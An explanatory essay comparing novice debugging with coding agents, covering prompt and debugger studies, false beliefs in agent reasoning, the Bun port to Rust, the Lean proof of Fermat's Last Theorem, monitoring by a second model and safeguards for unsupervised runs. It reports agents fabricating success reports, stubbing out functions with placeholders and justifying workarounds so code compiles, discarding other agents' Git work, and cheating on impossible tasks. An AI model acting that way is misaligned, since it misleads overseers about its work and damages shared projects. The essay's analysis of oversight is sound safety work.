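*Improving Debugging Skills in the Classroom* (Michaeli and Romeike, 2019) tested whether teaching a debugging method helps. Two classes of 15- and 16-year-olds had the same teacher and were learning Java. Both began with debugging exercises. One class of 13 students then spent about ten minutes learning a systematic procedure, while the other, with 15 students, kept practising.

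The first class had a poster listing the steps to follow: identify the type of error, form a hypothesis about its cause, test it, and undo any change that did not help. In the exercises that followed, the median student in this class fixed four of nine errors, compared with two in the other class. If the lesson had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. When asked whether they could solve the exercises easily, students in the first class gave an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.5 in the other class.

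The experiment supports the idea that novices lack a method, but it does not isolate the effect of teaching them one. Michaeli and Romeike did not assign students to the classes at random, and the worksheets reminded the first class to use the procedure, so the reminder may explain part of the gain. The lesson also taught students that there are different kinds of error, which they had not realised although they met them regularly. Nobody recorded how the students debugged, so it is uncertain how many of them tested hypotheses.

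Earlier experiments, which Michaeli and Romeike review, had mixed results:

- Carver and Risinger gave schoolchildren an hour of debugging training within a longer LOGO course, using a flow chart. The children moved from brute force to a more systematic approach, but there was no control group.
- Böttcher and colleagues taught university students to find a bug by repeatedly halving the part of the program that could contain it. Few applied the procedure, and students soon went back to "poking around".
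- Allwood and Björhag gave some Pascal students written debugging instructions. These students fixed more bugs than the others, although their strategies looked no different.

*The Hands-Up Problem and How to Deal With It* (2025), which looks at teachers' experiences of debugging, notes that reviews find generally positive effects from teaching debugging, but that many of the methods have been studied only once. *PRIMMDebug* (2025), which introduces a teaching aid for secondary pupils, also calls the initial results positive. A debugging procedure therefore seems to help some novices, provided they use it.

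### What longer instructions did for agents

A developer can give an agent a procedure by writing it into the prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model. This is much like Allwood and Björhag's written notes. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same models in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. SWE-agent's prompt has about 350 characters, while OpenHands's has 5,602 and sets out an eight-phase workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, a gain of about 19 points. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 66.6% to 70.4%, a gain of about 4.

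The newer model still failed a third of the tasks with the short prompt, so a larger gain was possible. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that stronger models develop their own strategies and depend less on the prompt. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was like a student who benefits from the poster, while Claude 4 Sonnet already worked as the poster advises.

But the two scaffolds also give the model different tools, so the longer prompt may account for only part of the 19 points. The short prompt also includes instructions to read the relevant code, reproduce the error, make the edit, rerun the script and think about unusual cases. Both agents therefore had guidance on method, though the longer prompt was sixteen times the length of the other. To isolate the prompt's effect, researchers would have to test both prompts in the same scaffold.

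Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the scaffold. Within SWE-agent, the success rate ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Mehtiyev and Assunção counted how often two agents agreed, meaning that both solved a task or both failed it. Agents with the same recent Claude model in different scaffolds agreed on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents with different models in the same scaffold agreed on 47% to 88%.

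Much of that contrast follows from the difference in solve rates. An agent that solves 15.1% of tasks and one that solves 66.6% must differ on at least 51.5% of them, so they can agree on no more than 48.5%. Among the agents that solved the most tasks, some with different models agreed almost as often as those that shared a model. The figures therefore show that the model largely determines how many tasks an agent solves, but they are weaker evidence that each model fails in its own way.

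### What debuggers did for agents

A debugger pauses a running program so that its user can inspect the values at that point. If agents guess because they can't see what a program is doing, access to a debugger should reduce the guessing.

The early results depended on the model. In debug-gym, an experiment from 2025, access to Python's debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a summary by Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*

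A model that can operate a debugger may still use it badly. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix a bug in Astropy. The first agent had no debugger. It edited the code, saw the same wrong output and tried another edit. The second had Python's debugger, which can step through a program one line at a time, but it exchanged 29 messages with the debugger and made no clear progress.

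Xiang and colleagues then built an interface that summarises what a function did during one call, including the values it received, changed and returned. Two existing agents solved 6.2% to 18.5% more tasks with it. At least some blind edits therefore seem to happen because agents lack information about the program, rather than because they tend not to investigate.

Daxerer and colleagues tested much newer models in October 2026. They put 610 single-line faults into 144 short Python programs and asked agents with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B to name the faulty line. The agents named the right line in 98.2% to 99.9% of runs when they had only the code and a description of the problem and could not execute anything.

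By comparison, the students in Fitzgerald and colleagues' study found 70% of the logical errors in a short program. Their task was harder because each program had several errors and they had to repair them, whereas the agents were told there was exactly one and only had to point to it. The models had probably also seen many of the original programs in training. Still, a gap of almost 30 points makes it unlikely that these models fail on short programs for the same reasons as novices.

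Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote the programs without changing what they do, which should make memory less useful. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. When the rewriting restructured the loops and conditions, GPT-6 Luna made most of its new mistakes by wrongly identifying a condition with a double negative as the bug, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The agent seems to have suspected code because it looked odd. Some students in Zander and colleagues' study found real errors in the same way.

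Encouraging the agents to use a debugger on the rewritten programs improved GPT-6 Luna's accuracy by 2.1 points and Qwen3.8's by 1.3, but did not improve GPT-6.1 Sol's. It also made the agents use 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the agents could choose whether to use the debugger, they opened it in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol and Qwen3.8 usually ran a short test script instead, and Luna usually ran nothing.

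The table compares how different aids affected a weaker and a stronger model in the same study. The figures for disguised bugs come from earlier work that Daxerer and colleagues cite.

| Aid | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Python's debugger, for repairing real bugs | GPT-4o: fewer repairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: more repairs |
| A longer prompt in a different scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: +19.4 points | Claude 4 Sonnet: +3.8 points |
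| Optional scripts and debugger, for repairing disguised bugs | Qwen 3.6: +16.8 points | GPT-5.4: +0.4 points |
| Encouragement to use a debugger, for locating faults in rewritten programs | GPT-6 Luna: +2.1 points | GPT-6.1 Sol: no change |

An aid seems to be useless or harmful to a model that can't use it, most useful to one that can use it and still needs it, and redundant for one that no longer needs it. GPT-6.1 Sol was already right 99.9% of the time, so it had almost no room to improve. People may show the same pattern, since the higher-scoring group in Moraru and colleagues' study seemed to gain more from clearer error messages. But learners of almost any skill would show this pattern, so it does little to explain why novices or agents go wrong.

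### Scaffolds that enforce hypothesis testing

Researchers can only recommend a method in a prompt, as a teacher does, but they can enforce one with a scaffold that controls the order of the steps. This makes agents easier to study than Böttcher and colleagues' students, who were free to ignore what they had learned.

*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) presents CogniGent, a scaffold for finding the code responsible for a bug. For each suspicious piece of code, one agent hypothesizes a possible cause of the bug. Other agents follow the function calls from that code and collect evidence, and a final agent judges how well the evidence fits each hypothesis.

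One of their examples is a bug in HBase, a database system. When HBase failed to restore a table, it put the table back from a safety copy. It should then have deleted the copy, but didn't. The code contained a correct instruction to do so, but HBase never reached it because it raised an error after putting the table back and left the function early. Somebody who suspected the deletion instruction would have found nothing wrong with it and had to look for another explanation. A search based on matching words ranked the faulty function 87th among the suspects, an earlier agent ranked it 8th, and CogniGent ranked it first.

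Across 591 bug reports, CogniGent scored 23% to 39% higher than earlier methods on a measure that rewards placing the faulty code near the top of the list. This fits the view that agents, like novices, do better when something makes them test their ideas. But CogniGent also differs from the earlier methods in how it searches the code and filters the candidates, and either difference could account for much of the gain. Samir and Rahman used fairly small models and measured only whether the system located the bug, so their results don't show that a frontier model would repair more bugs with the same scaffold.

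### Correcting what an agent believes

Wang, Huang and colleagues ran the most direct causal test in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026). They studied 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro tasks by DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, which all show their full reasoning. Another model split the reasoning into separate, checkable claims, such as what a function returns, and compared them with the code. An average run contained 191 of these claims, and at least 9.6% were false.

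For each of the 188 failed runs, a researcher worked out which changes would make the patch pass and searched the agent's reasoning for false claims behind the defects. Such claims appeared in 127 runs (68%). The researchers then replayed these runs from just before the agent submitted its patch, each time sending it a message that corrected one claim. In 162 of 182 replays (89%), the agent repaired the defect linked to that claim, and the median change was only 13 lines.

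In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to stop ordinary users of NodeBB, a program for online forums, from creating certain reserved tags. The agent considered whether capital letters should matter and settled on an exact match ("Probably exact"). But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so a user who typed LOCKED could still create the reserved tag `locked`. The agent could have found this by reading the code that stores the tags.

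Only 21 of the 182 corrections (11.5%) made the whole task pass. Some patches had other defects, and in other cases the hidden tests did not cover the defect the agent had repaired. In the remaining 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim that directly caused the defects. In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly planned to move a function into a new file, then deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one.

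The replays are good evidence that false beliefs kept many defects in place, but they don't show where the beliefs came from. The researchers wrote the corrections knowing what was wrong with each patch, so each one gave the agent both the missing fact and a hint about where to look. A useful control would be to ask the agent to recheck the same code without saying what is wrong. An agent that then corrected itself would have needed only a reminder, while one that still needed the fact probably lacked the knowledge.

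The kinds of false claim suggest that missing knowledge was common. Agents were wrong in 13.5% of their claims about existing code, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. Only one in nine confirmed errors involved a wrong or nonexistent object. More often, the agent named the right function but misdescribed what it does. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that agents have to infer a function's behaviour from code they have only partly read.

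Novices, like coding agents, often have partial knowledge, but their gaps are usually in the programming language. Once a pupil learns that Python runs lines from top to bottom, they can use that knowledge in every later program. An agent's gap concerns a particular project, so reading the relevant files doesn't help it with the next one. The causes are similar, but the remedy for novices only partly applies to agents.

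### Whether agents develop from novices into experts

If agents fail for the same reasons as novices, stronger models might be expected to fail more like experts. Any such change doesn't seem to come from having fewer false beliefs. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8 solved 61 of the 100 tasks, compared with 44 for Qwen3.6, but made 2.3 times as many false claims. It reasoned at greater length, especially about how the existing code worked, so it had more opportunities to be wrong. Across all four models in the study, 97% of successful runs contained a false claim.

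This resembles the behaviour of Vessey's expert programmers, whose first guesses were no better than the novices' but who were less committed to them. In one successful run, Qwen3.8 started from the assumption that a software library would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, then corrected it when its own check failed. In other successful runs, a false claim did no harm because the patch did not depend on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues do not report how often each of these happened.

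Kim and colleagues' *Coherence Collapse* lets readers compare a much weaker model with a much stronger one in the same scaffold. The table shows how far each model got in its failed runs, judged against the reference patch.

| Where the run went wrong | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B, PolyBench | GPT-5, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 41.1% | 6.7% | 99.2% | 18.8% |
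| Opened them but did not see the right functions | 11.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% |
| Saw the right functions but edited something else | 2.4% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but got the repair wrong | 45.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| Failed runs with enough data | 253 | 163 | 353 | 208 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-8B often failed to find the right file, much as novices fail to find bugs. GPT-5 usually found the right functions but then got the repair wrong. The difference between the two models resembles that between a novice and an expert, but the causes may not be the same.

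The percentages exaggerate the contrast. GPT-5's 68.1% amounts to about 111 runs and Qwen3-8B's 45.5% to about 115, so the two models found the right functions and then got the repair wrong about equally often. But GPT-5 failed to open the right files in only 11 runs, compared with 104 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison leaves out about 180 of Qwen3-8B's failed runs, because Kim and colleagues could not extract enough data from them.

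GPT-5 looks less expert on PolyBench, where it most often failed by opening the right file but not seeing the right function. Its better performance on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to memory, given what OpenAI found about that benchmark.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about the location was lowering GPT-5's success rate. They reran it on SWE-bench Verified with a message that confirmed the right file whenever the agent opened it. The success rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, so most of the failures remained even with this confirmation.

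People also make wrong repairs in the right place, as several students did with the memory bug in Arafa and colleagues' study. The students in Fitzgerald and colleagues' study rarely did so once they had found a bug. But a student who has found a bug knows what is wrong, whereas an agent can edit the right function for the wrong reason, particularly if the function is long. Some of GPT-5's failed repairs may therefore be failures to find the bug.

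The closest human counterpart to GPT-5 may be an experienced programmer who is new to a project. Such a programmer writes sound code but may put it in the wrong part of the design, which an expert who knew the project would be less likely to do. The best agents made this mistake on ten of the twelve short tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined, several of which human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes.

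Even this comparison fits only some of the runs. On the Django task about two-digit years, GPT-5 found the right lines but submitted a change to an unrelated file. That is hard to recognise as an expert's mistake, but it isn't typical of a novice either, because a beginner would probably not have found those lines in a project the size of Django.

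## What this implies for running coding agents unsupervised

A developer who gives an agent a task has to decide how closely to watch it. In an unsupervised run, nobody checks or corrects the agent between the instruction and the result. The research on how agents fail suggests an argument for caution:

1. When a run fails, the agent has usually made the decisive error early.
2. The error tends to stay hidden for some time.
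3. Agents seldom correct such an error once they have built on it.
4. An agent's report of success is unreliable.
5. So an unsupervised run can end badly without anybody knowing.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, which a single case would prove. A developer also needs to know how often it happens and how much harm it does. In Zhao and colleagues' Terminal-Bench study, agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, or about 17% of all runs. But those agents used models from 2025 and failed two-thirds of the time. An agent that failed one task in ten and fabricated success in the same share of its failures would do so in 2.6% of its runs.

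### Early errors that stay hidden

The best evidence on timing comes from the same study. Its failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. In those runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

The median recovery window, from an agent's decisive error to the point of no recovery, was only one step. No steps remained after 39% of decisive errors, while 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The median error and the median point of no recovery are five steps apart, but that gap is not the typical recovery window. For example, if three agents make their errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and pass the point of no recovery at steps 12, 8 and 13, the medians are 7 and 12, yet two of the three agents have only one step to recover.

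Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, where the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. A language model labelled these faults, but people had already marked the decisive step in 88 of the runs. The model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those 88 runs, and in the rest it was usually earlier.

Early errors are not very surprising, because an agent has the most chances to ruin a run near the start, when it decides where to work and what to build. The figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show that a run with an error at step 7 is likely to fail.

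Zhao and colleagues describe GPT-5 building a website in the wrong folder, an example that shows how long an error can stay hidden. The agent started in `/app` and had to move into the project's repository.

| Step | What the agent did | What the computer printed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Searched for the repository and used `cd` to move into it | Nothing |
| 6 | Asked Git for the current branch and tried to create a new one | Nothing |
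| 7–22 | Wrote the pages of the website in `/app` | No errors |
| 23 | Asked Git to prepare the finished pages for saving | "not a git repository" |

The command at step 2 passed the search result straight to `cd`. The search probably found nothing, in which case `cd` would have stayed in the current folder without printing an error. Git normally prints an error when run outside a repository, so it is unclear why step 6 produced no message.

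Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no recovery at step 6, but the pages still existed at step 23, and a person could probably have moved them to the right place in a minute. So someone who checks a run late may still be able to save it.

### Whether a monitor can catch the errors

A second model could monitor the run instead of a person. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run, without the outcome, and asking it to judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. They used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

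The monitor identified 18.2% of the openings that were past recovery when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's core requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but they came late. Depending on the version, it flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery.

| Cause of the failure | Recognised from the task's name | Recognised with the requirements |
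|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

The requirements made the most difference when the error was a failure to meet one of them. A monitor that hasn't been given the requirement for a search box on a website can't tell that the agent has left it out. The requirements mattered less for obstacles such as a missing program, which usually show up in the agent's behaviour.

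The test was hard because whether a run is past recovery depends on what the agent does later. A supervisor would often be content just to know that something looks wrong. The monitor could also only read, so in the website run it would have seen the same blank output that misled the agent. A monitor that could run its own commands might have checked the folder.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the experiment, where half the runs were failures. The monitor raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early openings from successful runs. Suppose 10 runs in 100 are past recovery and the monitor flags 29% of them. With the same false-alarm rate, it would catch about three failing runs, miss the other seven, and wrongly flag about two healthy ones.

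### Recovery and reports of success

In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, agents did not respond in time to most of the visible signs of trouble, and many of those that tried to recover repaired the wrong problem. But in 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent had overcome at least one error. Adding the 1,184 failures gives roughly 1,617 runs in which something went wrong, and 27% of these succeeded. The comparison is rough, since the errors that agents overcame may have been milder than the ones that caused the other runs to fail.

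How often an agent recovers from its errors depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the model. Anthropic's Fable 5, from 2026, passed 83.8% of attempts on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. If 71% of its successes also included an error, it recovered in about 79% of the runs where something went wrong. On version 3.0 it passed 33.8%, and the same calculation gives 27%. Nobody seems to have measured how often Fable 5 makes and overcomes errors, so these recovery rates are only illustrations. But they suggest that agents seldom recover on tasks near the limit of the model's ability and often do on easier ones. A better model will therefore still need supervision if its users give it harder work.

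When an agent nearly always succeeds, nearly all its claims of success are true, whether or not it ran a test. About two-thirds of the unsupported claims that Shu and colleagues found in runs from early 2026 were true. But a false claim reads like a true one, so a developer can't tell from the report alone which runs to check.

### The Bun port

Agents have also finished, with very few people involved, jobs far larger than any benchmark task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 agents worked at once on Bun's 535,496 lines of code, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and they finished in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

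Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which indicates that the new version was already running on a great many computers.

Sumner relied on an unusually good set of tests for much of the supervision. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation, and they make more than a million checks. Sumner accepted the port only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Two other agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

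This was still not an unsupervised run. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when he saw a problem. For example:

- About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the project began running Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's work. Sumner banned these commands.
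- When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The compiler could not have revealed the placeholders, because a program full of empty functions can compile. The tests would probably have exposed many of them, but only much later, when the agents had built more code on top of them.

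Some errors got past both the tests and Sumner. He lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. One came from an assertion, an instruction that checks whether a condition holds. This assertion also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed. In Bun's Zig code, everything inside an assertion runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose runs only in debug versions, which developers use for testing. The feature therefore worked in debug versions and failed in the released ones.

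Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had used the number 64 as a placeholder and commented that the real value would come in a later phase. The placeholder remained and cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The other large job came closer to being unsupervised. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked "largely autonomously" and wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Claude's proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

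The agents worked from an existing argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, identifies it as a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. People also had to reorganise the work. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news article, reports that the early agents lost track of the project as it grew, and that the researchers moved them to a platform that kept a map of which theorems they had proved and which they could attempt next. The researchers gave the agents little mathematical guidance.

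Two premises of the argument for caution don't hold in Lean. The checker catches any faulty step it reaches, and nobody has to take an agent's word that it has finished. Agents may still have made errors early and repaired the wrong things, but this would have wasted only time and computing.

A person still has to make sure that the agent proved the right statement and didn't add an assumption that makes the proof easy, even when the checker accepts the proof. Anthropic therefore compared the theorem with the version in Lean's main library and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks take far less work than reading 13 million lines.

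Lean also doesn't control what agents do to the computer while they work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic added several layers of safety controls when it later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents.

### Work that a program cannot check

Ordinary debugging has no check as strong as Lean, and often none as good as Bun's tests. An agent translating a program can check its work against the original, but an agent fixing a bug has to change what the original does, and the project's tests often pass while the bug is still there.

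Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its researchers found none of the designs useful.

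Experts reject many papers by people too, so these results show that agents fell short of a demanding standard, not that they fail at routine software work. But routine work also requires judgement. For the Matplotlib bug that doubled a figure's resolution each time somebody reloaded it, a test can check the resolution after loading, but it can't easily check whether the fix belongs in the code that saves the figure or the code that displays it, which the best agent got wrong.

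A developer can make a fix easier to check by writing a test that reproduces the bug before the agent starts. If the agent writes the test instead, a false belief about the bug might end up in both the test and the fix.

### Whether agents ask for help

Teachers often have the opposite problem from someone supervising an agent, because they get too many requests for help. *The Hands-Up Problem and How to Deal With It* reports interviews with nine secondary-school teachers who taught Python. One said that at least half the class asked for help all the time. Another said that having up to 25 programs to debug in a single lesson was "beyond the capability of the human". Pupils generally stopped debugging once they had raised a hand, so their work could stall for a long time while they waited for the teacher.

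The interviews don't show how common this is, because the teachers volunteered through a research newsletter and nobody counted how often pupils raised their hands. They also suggest that some pupils who need help don't ask for it. One teacher described pupils who got stuck and sat in silence, which is easy to miss in a busy room. Other pupils, like Beth with her broken game, don't know they need help.

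*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 75 programming tasks in two forms to see how agents work with a user. In one, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and gradually revealed the remaining requirements. The agent had a tool for messaging the user.

| Model | Tasks solved with all requirements at the start | Tasks solved with a simulated user |
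|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Failing to ask explains only a small part of the drop. The two best models eventually covered more than 90% of the goals on average. When the researchers classified the errors in 287 failed runs, forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and assumptions that the agent should have checked with the user made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned a requirement.

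The agents had instructions to consult the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. Wang and colleagues judged that agents had failed to ask for clarification in 12 of 95 failed runs, but those runs had no human participants. The impossible tasks in Zhong and colleagues' study are more informative, because GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag the task for a human. At least some agents seem to ask for help when they have noticed a problem and can easily report it.

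This kind of help doesn't address errors that the agent hasn't detected. In the website run, GPT-5 treated the wrong folder as the right one and didn't ask for help. A supervisor who waits for questions will miss agents like this one, just as a teacher who helps only students who raise their hands will miss Beth.

With 64 agents to watch, Sumner was in much the same position as a teacher with a full class. One of the teachers gathers the pupils who have the same error and demonstrates the answer on the board. Similarly, Sumner changed the instructions for all the agents instead of correcting their code by hand. This works well for a mistake that many agents make, but it doesn't help with a single forgotten number.

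### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues listed the safeguards that could have detected the error and acted on it. They did not run any agents with these safeguards in place. The table shows their judgements alongside the closest practical evidence. The percentages overlap because more than one safeguard could have caught the error in the same run.

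| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached | Nearest practical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | A general reminder led one model to use an overlooked solution file in 53% of runs instead of 37% |
| Going back to a saved checkpoint | 37% | Five correct patches that agents had lost passed the tests when researchers recovered them |
| Stopping an agent that is making no progress | 40% | Small repair tasks went better when researchers erased the failed attempts and started again |
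| Having an independent judge read the evidence | 74% | A monitor recognised 28.8% of the points at which a run was past recovery |
| Restricting which actions are allowed | 32% | Sumner banned some Git commands after agents had disrupted each other's work |

**Early checks** take little effort and address false premises, the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' study. Deciding what to check is harder, because an agent makes many assumptions and treats few of them as uncertain. A scaffold could always check a few facts that often matter, such as the current folder, the user account and whether the tests run at all. This would have caught the failed `cd`, but not a false assumption about how a particular function behaves.

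**Checkpoints** help only if the plan was sound. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo changes outside the agent's own files. Wang and colleagues cite research on frameworks in which an agent restored to an earlier state can make the same payment twice.

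**Limits on repair attempts** are easy to set too low. Zhao and colleagues recommend capping an agent's recovery effort because successful recoveries were typically shorter than failed ones. But the successful ones had a median of 5 steps, so a limit of 5 would have cut off up to half of them. When an agent reaches the limit, it makes more sense to question the diagnosis, or to start again without the record of failed attempts, than to end the run.

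**Independent verification** could in principle catch the widest range of failures, but the monitor's poor results show that its effectiveness depends on what the checker can see and do. A reviewer who reads the same record as the agent can be misled by the same gap in it. It helps if the reviewer has the requirements, can run the program and doesn't see the agent's justification. Bun's reviewers had only the changed code, and they caught faults in code that had compiled, including one where the program freed memory that another part was still using. Sumner did not run the port without reviewers, so we don't know how many regressions they prevented.

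Checking the finished program is not always enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. Developers can inspect trajectories with existing tools but rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. After a run like the one with the website, they could add a rule that an agent must confirm its location after every move.

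**Permissions based on reversibility** are the only measure here that doesn't depend on someone noticing the error. An agent might freely read files and edit its own copy of a project, but need approval to delete shared data, publish a program or spend money. An undetected mistake would then usually damage only the agent's copy, which can be discarded. If the argument for caution is right, this is the most valuable safeguard, because it still works when early checks and monitors fail.

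It is also the one with the least evidence in Wang and colleagues' study, where 92 of the 95 runs involved no action on a shared or outside system. It can also be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. Setting work aside in Git is harmless for one programmer, who can bring it back with another command, but it caused trouble when many agents shared a folder. Written rules may not be enough. Some of Bun's tests used up the machine's memory, connections or disk space, and Sumner found he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit what the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

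Every approval also takes a person's time. A developer who has to approve each command faces constant requests, like a teacher whose students all need help, and will probably start approving without reading. Giving each agent its own copy of the project reduces the number of requests, because an agent that can damage only its own copy needs permission just once, before merging its work into the shared project.
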